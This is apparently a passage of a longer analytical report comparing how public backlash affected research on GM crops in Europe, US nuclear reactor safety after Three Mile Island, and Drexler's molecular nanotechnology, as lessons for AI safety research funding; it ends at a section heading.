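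The first large shipments of GM soybeans arrived from the United States that autumn. The American company Monsanto had altered the plants to survive its weedkiller Roundup, which made weeding easier for farmers but did not benefit the people who ate the beans. Exporters mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and many processed foods contain soy, so shoppers could not easily avoid the GM beans. By contrast, two British supermarket chains had been selling GM tomato purée since early 1996. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. This suggests that many shoppers would accept GM food if they could choose it and benefited from it.

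In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, announced on British television that GM potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats. *Science, safety, and trust* reports that the institute suspended Pusztai, banned him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract. The experiment, published in *The Lancet* in 1999, used potatoes modified with a snowdrop gene for a protein that protects against pests. The rats' stomach linings thickened whether the protein came from GM potatoes or had been mixed into ordinary ones. However, part of the intestine grew abnormally only in rats that ate the GM potatoes, and Pusztai and his co-author suspected that the gene transfer itself had caused this. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion.

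Pusztai's job was to test the safety of GM food, so he is an example of a safety researcher who suffered for giving a warning. But the punishment came from his employer, and to many people it suggested a cover-up, much as an official's resignation on grounds of conscience does.

Food companies reacted quickly. The British frozen-food chain Iceland had already banned GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. By the spring of 1999 Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé's British business had promised to remove them, and shops stopped selling the tomato purée. Once the largest sellers had given in, smaller ones had little to gain by keeping GM ingredients.

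In Eurobarometer surveys for the European Commission, support for GM food fell from half of respondents in 1996 to 39 per cent in 1999, rose to 42 per cent in 2002, then fell to 32 per cent in 2005 and 26 per cent in 2010, although the later surveys covered more countries. An index of optimism about biotechnology as a whole also fell steeply until 1999, but it had recovered by 2005, and medical uses remained popular throughout. In 2010, 55 per cent of respondents supported an apple modified with genes only from apples or close relatives, while 33 per cent supported one with genes from elsewhere.

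The trend in opinion since 2010 is less clear, because surveys have asked different questions. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, argued that Europeans have become much more relaxed, because the share worried about GM ingredients fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. But the 2005 survey asked people how worried they were about each risk in turn, while the 2019 survey asked them to pick up to five topics that concerned them most. Someone who disliked GM food could leave it out in 2019 because pesticides and hormones seemed worse. EFSA's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3* (2025), a survey for the EU's food safety agency, used the newer question, and 25 per cent picked GM ingredients. Only 6 per cent mentioned genetic modification or biotechnology when asked to name their food worries unprompted. GM food is therefore a low-priority concern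 for most Europeans now, but they may still dislike it.

### From a halt in approvals to the law of 2026

The EU approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998 and then stopped approving new GM crops. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. No law imposed this halt, so officials called it a "de facto" moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

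By then the EU had the stricter rules. Directive 2001/18, which took effect in October 2002, governs field trials and commercial planting. Under the labelling rules, a product made from a GM plant needs a label even if no trace of the modification remains in it. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes this strictness to perceived public scepticism and skilful lobbying by environmental groups. The labels were supposed to give shoppers a choice, but in most EU countries almost no labelled GM food is on sale.

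Several governments still objected to planting. In France the area planted with GM maize rose from about 490 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, while activists vandalized many of the fields. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, France banned the cultivation of all GM crops in 2014. A year later a new directive let each EU country restrict planting, and only 11 of the 28 members officially chose to keep planting legal. In 2018 Spain and Portugal grew all of the EU's GM crops, about 121,000 hectares of a single type of insect-resistant maize.

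In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that GM law also covers gene-edited plants, in a case that French campaign groups had brought over plants bred by mutation. Gene editing is a newer technique that changes a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point and can produce the same kind of change as a natural mutation. *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries* explains that the court relied mainly on how little experience anyone had with the method. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that the law was unfit for some of the new techniques.

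The EU finally changed the law in 2026. According to the European Commission, the Parliament and Council adopted the new regulation on 17 June, and it came into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028. *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (European Parliament, 2026) describes the two categories it creates. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional, unless breeders have made them tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. More heavily altered plants stay under the old GM rules. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route to market.

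The new law already faces challenges in court. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a lawsuit in September, citing fears for health and complaining that the law was only about business, according to the Czech magazine Týden. A group led by a German association of organic plant breeders has also sued, according to the campaign group GMWatch in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. If the law survives, its simpler route will open almost thirty years after the last approval before the halt. Any field that hopes to wait out a public scare risks a similar delay, because strict rules can outlast the alarm that produced them by decades.

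### The empty trial fields

Before developers can sell a GM crop, they must grow it in small outdoor field trials to see whether the inserted gene is stable and whether the plant harms people, animals or the environment. The number of new trials is therefore a good measure of applied research. Germany's Robert Koch Institute counted applications for field trials in EU countries by the year planting was to begin, and GMWatch (2002) reproduced its figures.

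| First year of planting | Applications |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 54 |
| 1994 | 170 |
| 1996 | 245 |
| 1998 | 251 |
| 1999 | 248 |
| 2000 | 145 |
| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002 | 49 |

*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports a 76 per cent fall in field trials between 1998 and 2001, based on the Commission's own database, which gives slightly different totals. The United States had no comparable decline over the same period. It registers far more trials than Europe, partly because it requires a new notice every year, while a European notice covers 2.6 years on average.

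The new directive did not bring the trials back. GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), which reproduces a news report on the Commission's first review of the directive, mentions a "steep decline" in most member states even after the directive came in. Ichim counted 868 notifications from late 2002 to 2018, but only about ten a year in the last five years, so the earlier years must have averaged around 70. Trials therefore partly recovered, then collapsed again after 2010. No new scare on the scale of 1996 to 1999 explains the second collapse. Ichim blames the directive's failure to support trials, along with hostile activists and repeated vandalism.

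At the time of the first collapse, two-thirds of large agricultural science companies in a survey by the Commission's research centre had cancelled at least one GM project, according to a 2003 *Nature Biotechnology* article reproduced by GMWatch. The companies and research institutions surveyed complained of an unclear legal situation, and Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* lists the uncertain market as another reason. In Belgium, the industry told the government in 2003 that it would apply for no more trials until the law was clear, and it stopped those already under way. A new decree in 2005 made little difference, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server.

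In January 2012, nearly eight years after the moratorium ended, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops intended only for the European market. It blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* linked the move to years of destroyed trials and public opposition.

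A university cannot move to North Carolina as easily as a company can. Between 1991 and 2001, according to Lheureux and Menrad, large companies accounted for 65 per cent of notifications, public research institutes for 12 per cent and universities for 4 per cent. The large companies concentrated on maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet, which farmers plant over vast areas. Public researchers also worked on tomatoes, fruit, trees and flowers, and they studied resistance to viruses and fungi more often than the large companies did. Lheureux and Menrad did not break down the yearly decline by type of organization, so their data can't show whether public research shrank faster. They expected large companies to continue moving their work abroad, small ones to give up on the technology, and young scientists to leave for the United States.

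The cost of approval also favoured large companies. In 2007 the agricultural economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and his colleagues estimated that it cost about 6 million to 15 million dollars to get one new type of GM maize approved in the main countries that grow and import it. A company can recover that money from seed sales over millions of hectares, but a university with a virus-resistant plum probably can't, and few universities have that much to risk. The three crops that Ichim lists as approved for cultivation in the EU are all types of maize from large companies. Many campaigners objected to corporate control of farming, but the strict rules they wanted made it harder for anyone except a corporation to bring a GM crop to market.

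These costs are weaker evidence about research itself. Many research trials were never meant to lead to a product, so the researchers did not need commercial approval. For them, hostile neighbours or nervous university administrators were probably a bigger obstacle than the price of a licence.

### More money for safety research, fewer places to do it

EU funding for research on the safety of GM organisms grew during the controversy. Over the 15 years from 1985, the European Commission supported 81 safety projects, involving more than 400 research teams, with about €70 million (Commission web page, quoted in Biofortified, 2010). Between 2001 and 2010 it launched 50 projects, mainly on safety, and gave them €200 million (European Commission, 2010). Average funding therefore rose from less than €5 million a year to €20 million. Inflation explains a little of the increase, and the EU's whole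 research budget was also growing, so the controversy may not have caused all of it. But EU funding for safety research did not collapse while GM crops were at their most unpopular.

Britain paid for one of the largest experiments. Its Farm Scale Evaluations, which began in 1999, tested herbicide-tolerant GM beet, maize and oilseed rape on farms across the country. Companies agreed not to sell the crops until the results were available. Farmers planted half of each field with the GM crop and half with an ordinary variety, and ecologists counted the weeds and insects in each half. The first results appeared in October 2003. GM beet and spring rape had fewer weeds than the ordinary crops, and fewer of the insects that depend on weeds, because farmers could spray a powerful weedkiller over the growing crop. GM maize had more weeds than ordinary maize, partly because farmers treated the ordinary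 crop with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. The government then refused to allow the beet and rape and accepted the maize with conditions, but the maize's maker withdrew it. Without the public alarm, Britain would probably not have run the experiment on this scale, or at all.

Some of the people who had raised the alarm attacked the experiment. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others tried to cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk that was part of the evaluations. They argued that the trial would spread GM pollen, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage the next year. Someone who believes that growing the plant outdoors is dangerous may see little difference between a commercial crop and a field trial to measure the risk.

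Activists also destroyed trials at public institutes in several countries, and the French biologist Marcel Kuntz compiled a list of such attacks in 2012. The attack at Colmar, in eastern France, is especially discouraging because a local committee that included opponents of GM crops had helped to guide the research. The national agricultural research institute, INRA, was testing GM grapevines there. In August 2010 a group of 65 activists tore up the vines so thoroughly that the scientists could not graft them again. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an account of the project, concludes that nobody can fully protect an outdoor trial and that a small part of the public will always refuse to talk. It also concludes that the committee's members improved the research by arguing over it, even though they kept their opposing views.

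Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in England, lost trials in the late 1990s. In 2012 campaigners threatened to "decontaminate" its new plot of GM wheat, which gave off a scent that repels aphids. The plot survived. The wheat had repelled aphids in the laboratory but did not do so in the field, a result that only an outdoor trial could have shown. A Rothamsted scientist who lived through both episodes describes them in *How to eat an idea* and adds that vandals have recently destroyed trials in Italy. In the Netherlands, the fear of protests was enough to block trials even though the government favoured GM crops.

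So researchers who studied GM safety had more money but fewer places to work outdoors. Grants can pay for feeding studies and laboratory tests whatever the public thinks. But scientists need field trials that nobody destroys to find out how far pollen travels or what happens to the insects around a crop. They also have fewer new crops to test if companies stop developing GM plants for Europe.

### Whether the caution was worth its cost

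The Farm Scale Evaluations give the best support for caution. Their first results showed that two of the three crops harmed farmland wildlife, which laboratory tests would have missed. American farmers have since had serious trouble with Roundup-resistant weeds, after relying too heavily on Roundup with crops that tolerate it. European shoppers also lost little from the delay, since the crops available were no tastier or healthier than ordinary ones. In GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, the groups now suing over the 2026 law say they fear that the new plants will harm farmers and food companies that sell GM-free products, as well as health and the environment.

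The evidence does not support fears that GM crops harm human health. After more than 130 research projects over 25 years, the Commission concluded that GM plants are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In two studies, the French biologist Gilles-Eric Séralini and his colleagues reanalysed company data on three types of GM maize and reported signs of harm in animals. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, EFSA examined both studies, disagreed with the conclusions of the first and found no new evidence of toxicity in the second.

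*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* argues that poorer countries were harmed most, because some rejected GM crops in response to European policy or false rumours from campaigners, such as a claim that GM maize causes sterility. The paper attributes malnutrition and early deaths to these decisions and argues that none was based on scientific evidence. This is overstated, because a country that sells food to Europe has a sound commercial reason to stay GM-free even if it believes the crops are safe, and it is hard to estimate how many deaths GM crops would have prevented. But the paper is probably right that European rules discouraged GM crops well beyond Europe.

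All of this is more relevant to the sale of GM crops than to experiments on them. Someone can think Europe was right to keep herbicide-tolerant beet off its farms and still think it was foolish to destroy the trials that measured the crop's effects.

### How much the warnings contributed

People in other fields, including nanotechnology, later feared that the same thing would happen to them. But the figures do not show that warnings made research collapse simply by frightening the public. Support for GM food fell from 50 to 39 per cent between 1996 and 1999, while applications for field trials stayed almost level. Applications fell from 248 for 1999, the first season after Pusztai's broadcast, to 145 for 2000, after supermarkets had abandoned GM ingredients and ministers had blocked new approvals. Companies plan trials some time ahead, so applications would be expected to lag behind a fall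 in public support. Even so, the timing fits the companies' own explanation, that they stopped because they no longer expected to be allowed to sell the crops or to find buyers.

Shopkeepers and ministers were responding to a public that campaigners had helped to alarm. But Greenpeace campaigned in the United States too, and American field trials did not collapse. BSE is an obvious difference. By 1996 Europeans had watched officials promise that beef was safe and then admit that it might have killed people, so a similar promise about soybeans did little to reassure them. American regulators had suffered no comparable disgrace.

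The warnings were also more persuasive because GM food offered consumers little benefit. Europeans accepted medicines from GM bacteria while they rejected GM food, though both came from the same basic technique. Farmers responded to benefits too. Spain has been under the same EU rules as Germany but has grown 95 per cent of the EU's GM maize, which resists a caterpillar that damages Spanish crops. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were free to grow it but stopped.

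Trade interests are harder to assess. The halt kept out some American maize that competed with European crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe. Europe went on importing GM soybeans for animal feed because its livestock farmers had no cheap substitute. By 2018 the EU had granted 100 approvals for feed and only three for cultivation. A government that sincerely believed GM crops were poisonous would be unlikely to approve them as feed, so many politicians were probably yielding to pressure because doing so did them little harm.

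The causes can't be weighed precisely, but the most likely account is that BSE destroyed trust, the soybeans gave people a reason to act on their distrust, and the warnings gave them specific dangers to fear. Shops and governments then damaged research, and the law prolonged the damage. If this account is right, the same warnings would have done much less harm in a country with trusted regulators and a popular product.

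Most of the warnings about GM crops in Europe came from environmental groups and organic farmers, who were outside the research field and opposed the technology itself. They wanted Europe to grow fewer GM crops, so the empty trial fields were largely a success for them. By contrast, Berg and his colleagues wanted their experiments to continue and wrote their warning with that in mind. The European case is therefore good evidence of what a hostile campaign can do to a research field, but much weaker evidence of what happens when researchers warn about their own work.

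## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

During the dispute over GM crops, European safety researchers gained funding but lost outdoor research sites. In American nuclear power, by contrast, electricity companies stopped ordering reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, while research on reactor safety expanded and then shrank for two decades.

### Warnings before the accident

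In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that if a large pipe broke, a reactor's emergency cooling might fail and the core could then melt. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, held long hearings, and some of its own safety researchers testified that they also had doubts. Local opponents of plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire learned enough engineering to diagnose each plant's faults, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

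At least one prominent insider faced a backlash from supporters of nuclear power for raising safety concerns. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had pressed for more work on reactor safety. Weinberg recalled that Congressman Chet Holifield told him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

But the warnings also helped to create a home for safety research. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office. At the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group, said the senators' staff who drafted the law wanted safety research that did not depend on the agency that promoted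 reactors.

The public was harder to persuade. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear power. That year, however, the state legislature banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

The years before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 are the best evidence this case offers about warnings alone, because nobody can separate the effect of later warnings from the effect of the meltdown. Even this evidence is imperfect, since a worker's candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975.

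### The accident

On Wednesday 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no health effects. But officials gave confused and contradictory accounts for days. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, uses a quotation as the title of each day's chapter: Thursday's is "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and Friday's is "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". That Friday the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, and more than 100,000 people left.

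A much narrower warning could have prevented the accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors asked it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in March 1979. Meanwhile, the public argument and much of the research were about large pipes breaking.

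### Cancelled reactors

Electricity companies were giving up on new reactors before the accident. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Devanney, in *the anti nukes scuppered nuclear*, argues that nuclear power was too expensive by 1975 and that the industry was dead before Three Mile Island. Devanney supports nuclear power, so he has no obvious reason to play down the harm its opponents did.

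The accident still did considerable damage to the nuclear industry. The NRC suspended the licensing of finished plants for about a year, then required changes to control rooms, staff training and emergency plans. Companies had to make many of these changes to half-built reactors, which was expensive. The yearly figures in Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* (2011) show that completions slowed around 1980 and picked up again in the middle of the decade. They also show no new construction permits after 1979, and the NRC did not approve another new reactor until 2012.

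The new rules on emergency planning also gave local opponents more power. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the owners finished a plant that cost about $6 billion. Suffolk County decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in the planning. The plant closed without selling power commercially.

Contrary to Devanney, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the accident halted the growth of American nuclear power and stifled innovation, and that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Their account starts from an old goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country was no longer on course for that goal well before 1979, so most of the losses they attribute to the accident would have happened anyway. More plausibly, the accident led to the cancellation of some half-built plants and delayed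 a revival. The Congressional Research Service (2003) still expected the industry's growth to depend mainly on economics, with gas and coal cheaper choices for new plants.

### More money for safety research

The NRC's research budget rose quickly after the accident, but it had already been rising. The figures below come from the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, part of a 1986 review of safety research, and from the NRC's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1981* (1980). They leave out most of the research office's staff costs. The last column adjusts approximately for inflation, based on the adjustment the National Academies applied to another research budget.

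| Fiscal year | NRC research, millions of dollars | Millions of dollars at 1985 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 52 | 100 |
| 1979 | 140 | 205 |
| 1981 | 209 | 255 |
| 1986 (planned) | 108 | 105 |

Fiscal year 1979 began in October 1978, so Congress had set most of that year's budget before the accident. About two-thirds of the growth in safety research funding between 1975 and 1981, adjusted for inflation, therefore came before the accident. Much of it paid for the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small working reactor in Idaho on which researchers could stage cooling failures. Earlier warnings about emergency cooling probably helped secure that money. If so, warnings of catastrophe helped expand safety research years before a catastrophe seemed close.

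The accident mainly changed what researchers studied. They had looked closely at large pipe breaks, which plants were designed to survive, and at complete meltdowns, but less at accidents that badly damage the core without melting all of it. In September 1979 the NRC's chairman wrote to the White House budget office that the accident had "predominantly influenced" the agency's requests. According to the letter (NRC, 1979), the research office had already moved 12 million dollars to questions the accident raised and wanted to spend 58.7 million on them the next year, nearly a third of its planned research money. The work covered small leaks, hydrogen behaviour, operator training and the displays operators relied on.

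Engineers could respond quickly because the government had paid for safety research facilities before the accident. Within days, engineers at Semiscale, an electrically heated model of a reactor, tested ways to remove gas from the cooling system and sent the results to the team trying to stabilize the plant.

### The industry inspects itself

The electricity companies set up two safety bodies within a year of the accident. The first was the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, led by Edwin Zebroski of the Electric Power Research Institute, the companies' joint research organization. The center's job was to recommend corrections and coordinate the technical work, according to an account of the industry's response published by the National Academies. The second was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for running plants and sends teams to inspect them. Some of the inspectors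 operate similar reactors elsewhere, as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest U.S. Facilities* explains.

A second accident anywhere in the country could have closed every company's nuclear plants, so each owner needed the worst operator to improve. Fear of the technology therefore helped safety work within the industry as well as at the regulator.

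Plants became more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by 1990. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. It is hard to say how much of this the new institute caused, because owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The inspections did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

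The industry's research funding did not grow in the same way. Adjusted for inflation, the Electric Power Research Institute's nuclear budget peaked in 1978 and was lower in every later year up to 1985. Only about a third of its nuclear spending in 1985 went to safety.

### The cuts of the 1980s

Between 1981 and 1986 the NRC's research budget fell by half in cash and by more after inflation, which left its purchasing power only slightly above the 1975 level. The agency ended its support for the Loss-of-Fluid Test and cut research on waste and on the health effects of radiation, but it protected some of the work the accident had made urgent. Spending on risk assessment doubled, and Sandia National Laboratories, which studied severe accidents, kept about $24 million a year.

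These cuts to safety research came as the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because companies were still finishing reactors they had ordered years earlier. A shrinking industry therefore cannot explain the cuts directly. The Reagan administration was cutting many civilian programmes at the time, and memories of the accident were fading. The same National Academies review, *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, also blamed poor management at the NRC, which struggled to explain to Congress and the budget office what its research was for.

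Human error had contributed heavily to the Three Mile Island accident, yet by 1986 the NRC had almost no research on human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. The agency rebuilt the programme at the end of the 1980s after another outside review. Its safety advisers later described a study of 20 serious events, which found that human performance accounted, on average, for more than 90 per cent of an event's importance (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, 2001).

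Research on new reactors also declined. In 1983 Congress ended the Clinch River project, a costly attempt to build a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. The Department of Energy still planned to spend about $182 million on civilian nuclear research in 1986, most of it on advanced reactors. But by fiscal year 1998 its funding for "true research" on nuclear applications had dropped to zero, according to John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, in the NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001). Safety research shrank but continued, because existing plants still needed a regulator that understood them.

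### Who pays for safety research

In 1981, licence fees brought in about 13 million dollars, less than 3 per cent of the NRC's budget. A 1990 law required the agency to recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. Those companies then had good reason to question every research project that did not help their own plants.

Harold Ray, an executive at Southern California Edison, told the NRC in 2001 that the decline in research resulted directly from these fees. He said he generally deplored the decline, but current plant owners could not be expected to pay for research on new kinds of reactor or for American leadership in nuclear safety. Ahearne gave a second reason: during the 1990s people expected plants to close early, so research for the future seemed less necessary. By 2001 the agency's research cost $78.5 million a year, including staff and work on nuclear waste. Panel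 members who estimated the shortfall put it at $4 million to $12 million a year.

Small budgets can also make research less independent. Lyman passed on a complaint from Kenneth Bergeron, a retired Sandia researcher who had studied whether one type of containment building could survive a severe accident. Bergeron said he had resisted pressure for four years to "whitewash" the problems, and that budget cuts had made researchers less objective. This is one man's account, reported by a critic of the industry. But a laboratory with one main customer and a falling budget has a reason to avoid unwelcome results.

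The fees became a bigger problem as reactors closed, because fewer companies were left to share them. In 2014 the NRC began a cost-cutting programme, which the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized. The programme ended some research on fire risk to save $935,000. In 2001 the NRC's safety advisers had reported signs that fires might pose as great a risk to reactor cores as all other causes inside the plant combined.

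Public fear raised spending on nuclear safety research while Congress funded it. Once the industry funded it, the research depended on the companies' finances and their willingness to keep paying, even though it was supposed to check those same companies. AI safety researchers employed by AI companies could face the same problem if a backlash or an ordinary slump hurt their employers.

### Fewer students and university reactors

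Students react to an industry's prospects as well as its present size. American universities awarded roughly 800 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering a year in the late 1970s and fewer than 200 around 2000. The number rose again in the following decade, when companies began to plan new reactors. The NRC's panel quoted a finding from 2000 that the numbers of independent nuclear engineering programmes and working university reactors had each fallen by about half since the mid-1980s.

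The NRC also cut its funding for university research. Universities' share of its research contracts fell from 4.3 per cent in 1981 to 2.9 per cent in 1986, and because the whole budget was shrinking, they lost about two-thirds of this funding. The loss of students and grants was enough to hurt universities, even without the approval costs that were part of the harm from Europe's rules on GM crops.

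The 1986 review had already warned that weak public support for nuclear power made careers in the field uncertain and left fewer people to recruit as safety researchers. Young engineers who avoid nuclear power because it seems to have no future are lost to reactor safety as well as reactor design. Budgets can recover in a year or two, but training an expert or replacing a closed research reactor takes much longer. Ahearne pointed out that the NRC's older inspectors were nearing retirement and that their replacements would have to come from the same decaying university departments.

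## Nanotechnology and the warning about self-replicating machines

Funding for nuclear safety research rose further after an accident showed what could go wrong. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, has had no comparable accident. Its best-known catastrophe warning came from the man who popularized the word, who wanted more research. Twenty years after his warning, the American government was spending more than a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, but almost nothing on the kind he had proposed.

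### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. Enough of them could build almost anything cheaply, including spacecraft and devices to repair human cells. Drexler later called this molecular manufacturing, because other scientists had begun to use "nanotechnology" for far less ambitious work.

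One assembler handles only a few atoms at a time, so a useful factory needs an enormous number, and the quickest way to get them is for assemblers to build more assemblers. Drexler gave the example of a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw material. Drexler warned that if tough replicators escaped and could feed on living things, they might destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

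Drexler expected people to love the idea of nanotechnology, not fear it. He later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had sketched a worst case because he worried the benefits would make people ignore the risks. He also argued that the potential for abuse made it essential for the United States and its allies to do the research.

The scenario reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a new danger, because they can copy themselves and a small group could release them. He had read Drexler's book in the 1980s but stopped worrying after physicists told him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronic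 circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy thought the dangers were greater than Drexler did, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

The timing was awkward for other nanotechnologists. Three months earlier, President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending on the field.

### Drexler against Smalley

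The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of the initiative. He had doubts about assemblers well before Joy's essay. In Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview, he said that because a robot's fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to place single atoms. They would also be too sticky to let go. A typical reaction also depends on 10 or 20 nearby atoms. Each can move in three directions, so the robot might have to control 60 movements at once. But he thought the method could work if the finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its tip.

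By September 2001 Smalley sounded much more certain. His Scientific American article on the subject, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, appeared under a line containing the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and the answer "never". According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, Joy's essay had made Smalley fear for government funding.

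Drexler replied with an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange in December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said he had never proposed a finger for every atom. His machines would position whole molecules so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or silicon. Drexler wrote back that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning arms, and that keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought very few reactions would work reliably that way. Neither man could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

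Smalley then changed the subject and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

Each man thought the other was risking a public backlash. Smalley believed that talk of disaster threatened support for the whole field. Drexler thought false reassurance would fail and leave Smalley's colleagues facing a "destructive backlash".

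### The study that Congress dropped

Congress was writing a nanotechnology law at the time. In April 2003 the political scientist Langdon Winner told the House Science Committee that ignoring public concerns about research had led to distrust and resistance. When the House passed its bill in May, almost everyone supported it, but the debate centred on the effects on society (American Institute of Physics, *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill*, 2003).

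The House version, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. If it was, the reviewers were to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form structures without a machine to place them. Chemists had already done this, so the new study could not settle the argument about assemblers. In *The Nanotech Schism*, a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper complained that the late change had made the study useless.

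An industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had lobbied for the change. Rawstern's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), a collection of comments on the law, includes the journalist Howard Lovy's account of what one of the group's executives told him. The group had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House bill's section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was troublesome. It wanted the government to concentrate on technologies likely to reach the market within about 15 years. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who sympathized with Drexler, thought companies were really afraid of frightening their customers. The group's head, Mark Modzelewski, called Drexler's ideas "comic relief" and compared Reynolds's worries to a drunk's hallucinations. Like the attacks on AI safety groups in 2026, this was a backlash against the people giving warnings.

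The final law still ordered a study of whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Congress had dropped the question of whether Drexler's technology could work but kept a question about how to control it. This fits the lobbyists' commercial argument better than it fits a plan to keep grey goo out of public view, though the lobbyists had objected to both subjects.

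The law authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for the rest of the field, divided among five agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was less than 1 per cent.

### Drexler withdraws the scenario

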